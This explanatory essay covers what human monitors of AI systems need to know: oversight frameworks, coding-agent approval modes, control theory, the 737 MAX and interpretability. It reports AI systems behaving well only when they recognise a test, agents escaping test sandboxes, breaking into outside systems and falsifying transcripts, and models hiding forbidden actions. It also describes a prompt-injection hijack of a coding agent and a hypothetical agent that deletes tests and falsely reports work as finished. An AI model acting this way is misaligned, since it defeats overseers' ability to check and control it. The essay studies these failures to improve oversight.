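# What human monitors of AI systems need to know, and where monitoring reaches its limits

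## What a human monitor of an AI system does

A human monitor of an AI system watches the system while it is in use and is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, software companies and armed forces give people this role, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. People have supervised autopilots, power plants and factory robots since long before modern AI, and much of what researchers know about watching machines comes from those settings.

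Suppose, for example, that an emergency department scans the head of a patient who may have bleeding in the brain. An AI tool analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a score for the probability of a bleed. A radiologist looks at the images and the tool's marks and decides whether the tool is right. If it has missed a bleed, she corrects the report. If it keeps marking bleeds that are not there, she tells someone who can have the tool changed or withdrawn.

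### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a version of this case to explain human oversight, which they define as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the person, train them and give them a place in its structure, rather than rely on whoever happens to be in the room.

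A human monitor continually observes what an AI system does and compares it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the monitor gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. This can fail if a cue reaches her too late or not at all, if she overlooks it on a crowded screen, or if she misreads it.

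Intervention is any act that changes what the system does, such as correcting an output, stopping a process, restricting the system's use or passing a decision to someone more senior. It requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks at that moment. Monitoring can occur without the ability to intervene, and vice versa. For example, a radiologist may spot a bleed the system missed but have no means of changing the report, or have full power over the report but never look at the scan.

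Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. At the lowest, handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second, error detection, she finds the faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, synergy, she corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would separately. Vigilance alone is not enough for synergy, because a monitor who overrides correct outputs adds errors of her own.

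### Who counts as a monitor

Several other people check AI systems without being monitors in this sense, and most of them are easiest to tell apart by when they work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) separates design time, run time and inspection time. A developer who tests the radiology tool before its release works at design time and can repeat a failed test without hurting a patient. An auditor works at inspection time, on records of decisions that have already taken effect. The monitor works at run time, on a case whose outcome she can still change.

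Users are harder to separate from monitors because they too are present at run time. The difference is that a monitor has a duty to reduce the system's risks. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, gives the example of patients who use a mental-health chatbot. A patient may well be the first to notice a harmful reply, but nobody has assigned her to reduce the chatbot's risks. An employee who uses an AI system at work can hold both roles at once. The radiologist, for example, uses the tool to make a diagnosis and oversees it by correcting its mistakes.

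The radiologist is also rarely the only person responsible for the tool. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. A designer might notice that the tool's accuracy has drifted over several months and retrain it.
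- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order that the developer retrain the model.

The layers depend on one another. A radiologist cannot retrain a model, and a designer who studies monthly averages will not catch an error in time to help the current patient, so they need to share information. For example, when the radiologist reports a run of false alarms, a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and informs the vendor. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found that splitting the work could leave neither overseer clearly responsible.

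### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the work of directing a machine that mostly runs itself. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that are otherwise automatic. The term is based on an analogy with a manager who gives general directions to subordinates, who turn them into detailed actions and report the results in summary. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

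The supervisor works in a cycle. She plans, instructs the computer, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience so as to plan better. While monitoring, she makes small adjustments at very short intervals. Intervening leads back to new instructions over a somewhat longer interval, and what she learns changes her plans more slowly still. Sheridan and Hennessy also accepted that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even if she had the information. Later AI systems have made this limit more pressing.

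The cycle was drawn up for machines that followed fairly detailed instructions. An AI agent has more latitude. It is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. A coding agent, for instance, receives a request in plain language, then reads files, runs commands and edits the program on its own. Supervising agents has become common work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

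In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how well the five steps fit this work. They observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects with their usual agents, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised. Planning and instructing had largely merged, because a plan written in plain language already serves as the instruction. The developers divided monitoring into watching the agent, waiting while it worked, and reviewing the finished result. While waiting, some supervised other agents, and one said he sometimes watched YouTube.

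Developers seem to pay far more attention to reviewing agents' work than to watching it in progress. Park and colleagues collected 1,114 excerpts about supervision from 30 online discussions; 366 concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. The counts measure what developers write about, not how they spend their time. But the 17 developers interviewed for Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also rarely watched their agents in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks, which an agent finishes quickly and a person can check at the end.

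That explanation comes from interviews in the summer of 2025, and it fits more recent practice less well. Some developers in the 2026 discussions described relying on a careful plan and leaving agents to run for days. A person who supervises this way is often not watching when something goes wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases *in the loop* and *on the loop* describe how a person's judgment enters the system's decisions. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report on autonomous weapons, defines both, along with a third phrase, *out of the loop*. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select a target and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. The phrases have since spread well beyond weapons, and *The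 End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives them much the same meanings for automated processes in general.

A coding agent can put the developer either in the loop or on the loop. Traditionally, the agent stops partway through a task to ask for permission to run a command or change a file, and the developer approves or rejects the request. She is in the loop for each action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a new default for many users of the company's coding agent. Software called an automated reviewer now checks each of the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the developer for permission. Otherwise she is on the loop, which means that she can interrupt at any time but the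 agent does not wait for her approval.

One reason for the change is limited capacity to review commands. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck writes for Anthropic that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People who stop approving each step can still supervise the agent. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users of Claude Code allow automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. The number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

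The phrases *in the loop* and *on the loop* can also make oversight sound stronger than it is. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, points out that many who use the phrase *in the loop* fail to define which loop they mean. The definition matters in software development, where a developer may read every line of code an agent writes but approve the commands it runs with little scrutiny. Those commands can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and of those who said they carefully checked all or most of an agent's code, 61% also said they often let at least one kind of action through without looking at it closely.

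### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system can reliably prevent harm only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In other words, she must have some action available that can avert the risk, know about both the risk and the action, be able to carry it out, and want to do so. Lacking even one of these can make her fail completely.

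Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A radiologist may see that the tool has missed a bleed, know what the report should say, be alert and want to help the patient. She still lacks causal power if the hospital's software accepts her correction but sends out the tool's original report. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option, and a stop button that does not work is another example.

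A developer with a working stop button, a clear head and good motives might still approve a command that deletes a folder because the request does not mention that the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. He lacks epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which he has to decide. He needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it must be good enough for the purpose.

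Self-control means being able to choose any of the courses of action open to you and to follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. This example also involves a loss of knowledge, since someone who stops paying attention soon loses track of where the vehicles are. A clearer example of failed self-control is an exhausted overseer who reads an alarm correctly, decides to stop the vehicle and falls asleep before pressing the button.

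The last condition, fitting intentions, fails most obviously when the overseer is malicious. For example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system could deliberately override high rankings for applicants of colour. The condition can also fail when the overseer is conscientious. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must guard against unfairness in an AI hiring tool but also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, these duties conflict, even for a manager who fully understands the problem and has full power to fix it.

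Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions, because they treat a competent person as one who is more likely to gain the knowledge, keep the self-control and use the power that the conditions require. The four conditions come in degrees, and they deliberately don't specify how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different amounts. The list is therefore better suited to finding what is missing from an arrangement than to certifying that the arrangement works. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and a monitor could satisfy all four conditions without anyone having shown such a reduction.

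Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. Someone placed in charge of a system that she can neither understand nor stop is therefore not morally responsible for reducing its risks, even if her job description or the law assigns her that duty. Gaube and colleagues consider such arrangements the most serious design failure because they create an illusion of human control.

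Time pressure makes all of this harder. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory and drew up a similar list of what overseeing them requires: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. They stress that the person has to act before a small divergence grows into a serious failure. Having a lot to check can be as hard to manage as having to act quickly. Faas and colleagues gave people twenty minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

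Whether a real monitor can meet the four conditions therefore depends on what she has to know about the system and everything it relies on or affects. It also depends on how she keeps that knowledge, and the skill to use it, while the system does most of the work, and on what she can still accomplish when the system acts faster than she can respond or produces more than she can read.

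## What it means to understand the AI system

A monitor can know how to operate an AI system, what its task involves, how it behaves, and how it works inside. These four kinds of knowledge are largely independent. A radiologist whose tool looks for bleeding in the brain may know its controls well enough to correct a report, silence an alert or switch the tool off. She knows the task because she has spent years learning what a bleed looks like on a scan and what else can resemble one. After some months she may also know how the tool behaves, for example that it rarely misses a large bleed, often misses a thin one close to the skull, and has raised more false alarms since its last update. She probably knows nothing about how it computes a score from an image.

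An engineer who helped build the tool might know a lot about how it works but be unable to read a scan. This is one more reason to divide oversight among several people, as Gaube and colleagues recommend.

Knowledge of how the system behaves is probably the easiest kind to lack, because neither a medical degree nor a lesson on the controls provides it. It also goes out of date. A model's accuracy can drift as patients or scanners change, and a supplier's update can suddenly change which cases the tool gets wrong.

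### Three tests of understanding

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which she uses to predict it and to choose an intervention. It need not be complete, or even correct about what happens inside the machine. A monitor's mental model is good enough if she can pass three tests:

- Prediction: she can say what the system will do in a given situation, including where it is likely to fail.
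- Explanation: when the system does something unexpected, she can find the cause, at least well enough to tell a one-off error from a fault that will recur.
- Intervention: she can foresee what will happen if she stops, corrects or restricts the system.

A monitor can pass one of these tests of understanding and fail another. Suppose a developer's coding agent often reports a task as finished while some of the program's tests still fail. He can predict this and check for it. One day the agent deletes several test files, and he cannot tell whether his own instructions led to this or whether the agent will do it again tomorrow. He stops the agent at once, but it was halfway through moving a customer database to a new format, and half of the records are now unreadable. He could predict the false reports, but he could not explain the deletions and did not foresee the damage his intervention would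 do.

### How many responses a monitor needs

Understanding is of little use without a suitable response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, worked out a minimum requirement for control, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose that eight faults can disturb a machine and that its operator has two buttons. The letters in the table stand for the results of pressing each button.

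| Fault | Result of button A | Result of button B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | e | a |
| 3 | b | f |
| 4 | f | b |
| 5 | c | g |
| 6 | g | c |
| 7 | d | h |
| 8 | h | d |

An operator who presses A for the odd-numbered faults and B for the even-numbered ones gets four different results (a, b, c and d), the fewest any strategy can achieve. Each result appears only once in a column, so with two columns it can occur for at most two faults, and eight faults must lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 results. Ashby summarized this limit as "only variety can destroy variety". If a is the only acceptable result, the operator will fail on at least six of the eight faults, however well she understands the machine.

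The law assumes that different faults always lead to different results if the operator responds to them in the same way. Many real controls don't work like that. Stopping a coding agent before it has changed anything has the same harmless result for dozens of different faults, so one button may be enough, though an aircraft in flight has no such button. The table also assumes that the operator knows which fault has occurred. If she cannot tell fault 1 from fault 2, having two buttons does not help her.

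### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later set out to prove a stronger claim with the engineer Roger Conant. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argues that nothing can control a system well without modelling it. Its examples of regulators include an airport control tower and the brain of a hunter aiming at a pheasant. People still cite the theorem as a mathematical proof that whoever controls a system must understand it, so it matters what the proof establishes.

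The system is in one of several possible states, S. The regulator sees the state and gives a response, R. The state and the response determine the outcome, Z. The regulator may always respond to a given state the same way, or it may respond partly at random, so the probabilities p(R|S) describe its behaviour. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes spread out.

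According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy has exactly one response to each state of the system. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean this function.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, all the responses it uses in any one state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that two of them led to different outcomes. The regulator could then choose the response whose outcome is at least as likely overall slightly more often. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. The second step is to simplify the regulator by keeping one response for each state and dropping the rest, since choosing at random among responses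 with the same outcome has no effect on the outcome.

Alfred Harwood gives an example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A system has three equally likely states. The regulator produces outcome z₁ in two of them, and in the third it produces z₁ or z₃ with equal probability. Outcome z₁ then has a probability of 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks the response that leads to z₁, the entropy drops to zero.

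### What the theorem does not show

The result is correct but much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The proof allows for equally successful regulators that respond partly at random, but Conant and Ashby set these aside as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof therefore shows only that some good regulators are models, even in Conant and Ashby's sense of the word.

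That sense also requires very little. Harwood observes that a regulator can satisfy the theorem by giving the same response whatever the system does, as long as this keeps the outcome constant, and it is hard to see how such a regulator models anything. "Good" requires little too, because it refers only to how predictable the outcome is, so a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350°F would count as good.

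Conant and Ashby concluded that the living brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. This may well be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A person who presses "stop" whenever a red lamp lights has one response for each state, but she may have no idea what the machine does or why the lamp is on. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the theorem provides no evidence that internal models are necessary, because its definition of a model is too permissive. The theorem also describes a perfect regulator that sees the system's state exactly, which no human monitor does.

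Several people have tried to repair the good regulator theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows for imperfect knowledge and for outcomes that depend partly on chance. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. Their theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs are partly the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Control engineers have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the principle says that, under certain technical conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. For instance, a device that completely cancels a steady hum has to generate the same rhythm itself.

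John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* offers the repaired version of the theorem that is closest to a monitor's situation. Its regulator receives data about a system but can keep only a limited summary, which it must rely on when it later finds out which of many tasks it faces. If every difference in the system matters for at least one of the tasks, the best summary has to record everything about the system that the data reveal. Such a summary is a model in something like the ordinary sense. A monitor who must be ready for many kinds of failure is in a similar position, but a monitor who only has to press a button when a lamp lights is not.

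Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper also distinguishes regulators that react to errors from regulators that react to the causes of errors. In their example, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air senses the cold through its skin and starts to produce more heat before its blood cools. A regulator that reacts only to errors can never remove them completely. Similarly, a monitor who knows what causes an AI system to fail can sometimes act before it fails, while one who sees only the outputs has to wait for a bad one.

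### What the pilots of the 737 MAX did not know

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people in charge of a machine don't adequately understand how it works. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

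Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. Pilots therefore didn't know that it existed, that a single faulty sensor could set it off, or that it would start again five seconds after they had corrected it. Some of what they did know was out of date. Pulling back on the control column had interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser on earlier 737s, but it did not interrupt MCAS on the MAX.

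On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Almost as soon as the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the warning for a stall. The instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose began to drop. The captain raised it again more than twenty times with the switches on his control column, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

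The crew had little chance of explaining what was happening. One broken sensor had caused the shaking, the conflicting instruments and the dropping nose, but only someone who knew about MCAS could connect the dropping nose with the other two. The crew could not make good predictions either, because they didn't know that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. At one point they extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS, but they had no way of knowing that this intervention was effective. Later they retracted the flaps, which allowed MCAS to start again.

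But the crew had another way to intervene that required no knowledge of MCAS. Two switches between the pilots' seats cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, and an existing checklist told pilots to use them if the stabiliser moved by itself. The same aircraft had suffered the same fault the day before. The crew on that flight, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, used the switches and flew on to their destination. They couldn't explain the fault, but they knew enough about what the switches did to survive it.

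Boeing had assumed that any crew would do the same. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the company had tested this assumption in a simulator. The test moved the stabiliser but did not include the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce, so the pilots in it faced a clearer problem than the pilots of flight 610.

After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew used the switches, which left them with a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel. The electric motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots had a better explanation of MCAS available than the Lion Air crew did, but they hadn't been trained to foresee what would happen when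 they used the switches at that speed.

These pilots needed to know when MCAS would act, which sensor it relied on, and what would and would not stop it. They did not need to read the software's code, and Boeing could have put most of what they needed on one page.

### Whether anyone can monitor a model that nobody understands

The developers of a large AI model could not write an equivalent page with the same confidence, because they do not fully understand the model themselves. This has led some people to doubt that human monitoring of such models is possible at all. The argument goes roughly as follows:

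1. To monitor a system, a person has to understand it.
2. To understand a system, she has to know its mechanism.
3. Nobody knows the mechanism of a large AI model.
4. Therefore, nobody can monitor a large AI model.

The claim that nobody knows the mechanism is well supported. Developers use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve, rather than writing its rules line by line. They can look up any of these numbers, but this does not reveal what the numbers do together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn this and are right to be. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the model.

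Some researchers now think the difficulty of understanding AI models has been exaggerated. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most of a model's neurons, the small units that make up the network, one at a time. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of what he examined had one main function, around 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Even a complete list of what each neuron responds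 to would not by itself let a monitor predict what the whole model will do during a three-hour task.

Researchers also risk finding explanations where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. So the premise seems right if it means that nobody has a full and reliable account of how a large model works, though researchers know a growing number of things about parts of it.

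Knowing how a system behaves is enough for much everyday monitoring, so the weaker step is the claim that understanding requires knowledge of the mechanism. People successfully supervise many things whose workings they can't describe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they knew what it did, at what dose, and to whom. A radiologist who has compared a tool's output with hundreds of confirmed diagnoses can predict many of its mistakes and foresee what will happen if she overrides it.

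The counterargument is that knowledge of behaviour comes from conditions somebody has already observed, and may fail in new ones. For example, when Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The original results were therefore a poor basis for predicting how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test.

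This is good evidence that a model's behaviour in tests can mislead, and that looking inside the model can correct the error. But the researchers found and changed one relevant pattern without knowing how most of the model worked, so the result doesn't show that a monitor needs a full account of the mechanism. They were also specialists who examined the model before its release, so the radiologist or the developer would have benefited from their finding but couldn't have made it.

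The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence. How much a monitor needs to understand the system depends on what she has to achieve. She can block an agent from reaching a forbidden server without knowing why it is trying to, but she needs to know why if she wants to tell whether it will try another route.

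In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), OpenAI later said that its software for checking models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had the software been running. No one would have needed to know how the model works internally to stop the agents.

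It was harder to work out afterwards what the agents had done. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found that they had succeeded in making small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not question the main model or examine its internal activity. Henry concludes that they had little evidence except the system's own description of itself.

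A monitor can stop or restrict a large AI model based on what it does, and can often predict its behavior in familiar conditions, so the argument doesn't prove that monitoring such models is impossible. She is much less able to predict the model's behavior when conditions change, or to explain something it has never done before.

### Interpretability as a source of knowledge for monitors

Interpretability researchers have increasingly turned from complete explanations to partial ones that people can use now. Nanda and colleagues described such a change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. It now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately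 or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that a model's written output may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers also need to investigate cases in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often depends on knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted.

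The most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together, giving a higher reward to descriptions that let the second copy recover more of the numbers. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

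However, accurately recovering the numbers does not guarantee that the description is true, and the training does not directly reward truth or clarity. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the whole approach, argues that nobody can trace which part of the internal activity led to a given description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts people want to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by confirming their main findings with other methods.

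Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activity directly. For now, tools that describe this activity in words seem most useful for the test of explanation, and mostly to specialists who have days to investigate. A monitor who receives such a description while an agent is running can rarely confirm it in time. She can treat it as a reason to pause the agent or look more closely, but would be unwise to treat it as an established account of why the agent acted.

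## Understanding what the system is connected to

A monitor could understand a model completely and still not know what its actions lead to. Suppose two developers, Maya and Tom, supervise identical coding agents at the same company, and understand and predict the agents' behavior equally well. Each agent asks for permission to change one line in a settings file to fix a problem on a test server. Tom sees that the new line is right for the test server and approves the change. Maya refuses because she knows that another program copies the file to all the company's servers every ten minutes.

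Tom has no false beliefs about the agent, and he could study the model for another year and still approve the change. He is also less able than Maya to correct the mistake. If she had approved the change by accident, she would know she had at most ten minutes to undo it, whereas Tom doesn't know there is a deadline.

Knowing where the agent's write access leads can replace some knowledge of the model. If Maya takes away the agent's permission to change the file, she no longer has to predict whether the agent will try to. Tom's knowledge of the model doesn't tell him which permissions to take away.

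Tom could ask the agent to find out what else uses the file, and an agent can often trace such links faster than a person. But he would have to think to ask, the copying program would have to be somewhere the agent can look, and he would be relying on the agent to tell him what its own actions can affect.

### The parts of the ecosystem

An AI system's *ecosystem* is everything it depends on or affects in use. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes part of it by dividing an agent into four components: the model, the instructions and guardrails it works under, the tools it can use, and the environment in which it runs. An agent on a company laptop can reach different data, and do a different amount of damage, than the same agent on a personal phone. A monitor also has to consider the people and organisations around the agent. Any part of the ecosystem can cause a failure even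 when the model behaves as the monitor expects.

Input data is whatever the system reads while it works, such as scans, emails and webpages, and some of it may come from an attacker. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, such as an email telling it to forward the user's last ten messages. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts by asking it to summarise a webpage. A monitor who knew only that the agent writes good summaries would have seen no risk in that request.

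Tools let the system act, and permissions limit what it may do with them. A password that a developer created for a test database might also open the live one. If the developer asks the system to clear out old test records, an ordinary command could delete real customers' records.

Other software and agents pass work to the system or act on its output, like the program that copies Maya and Tom's settings file. Some agents also give parts of a task to other agents that work in parallel. One might rename a column in a table while another writes a report that relies on the old name. The report would then be wrong even though each agent did its own task correctly.

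In practice, users decide what the system is used for. A radiologist may know that her tool is unreliable on children's scans but not know that the evening shift has started using it on children.

The organisation decides who does what and who informs whom. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no one could have discovered the connection by examining the models alone.

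Finally, the supplier can change the model. Suppose a hospital has set its radiology tool to raise an alert whenever the score for a bleed is above 0.7. The supplier then releases a version that separates bleeds from healthy scans more accurately but gives lower scores overall, so a bleed that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.6 and no longer triggers the alert.

### Normal accidents

Each of these failures has a fairly simple cause that one missing fact would reveal. It is much harder to foresee what happens when several small faults combine. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems make such combinations inevitable.

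Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed, which blocked their water. A relief valve on the reactor then opened to release pressure, as it should, but stuck open. A lamp in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the lamp showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The reactor was losing water through the valve, but the operators thought it had too much, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

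Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a system with *tight coupling*, the parts have little slack between them, so trouble in one spreads to the others before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems rarely become disasters. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are common. He accepted that most accidents begin with the failure of a single component.

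The two properties also call for different kinds of organisation. Complexity favours giving people on the spot the freedom to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling favours strict central procedures because improvising takes too long. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both well.

Perrow's theory offers no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The two properties are still useful to a monitor because they direct her attention to what else an action could affect and how long she has before it does.

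An AI agent with a web browser makes new connections as it works, so nobody can list them all in advance. The power plants Perrow wrote about lacked this source of complexity, because a plant's pipes stay where the builders put them and an engineer can look them up on a drawing.

### Process models

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when no component fails. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a signal generated when its legs unfolded as a sign that it had landed, and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, but the designers had not allowed for how these parts would interact.

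Leveson explains many accidents through the *process model*, a controller's representation of whatever it controls. It covers how the parts relate, their current state and how that state can change. It may be only a few variables in software, or part of a human controller's mental model. The controller chooses its actions based on this model, so when the model is wrong, an action that seems sensible can cause harm. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed a valve was closed when it was open.

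A controller's model of the process may be wrong from the start. It can also become wrong when the process changes and feedback about the change is missing, misleading or late. According to Leveson, the resulting control can be unsafe in four ways: the controller omits a needed action, takes a harmful one, takes the right action at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

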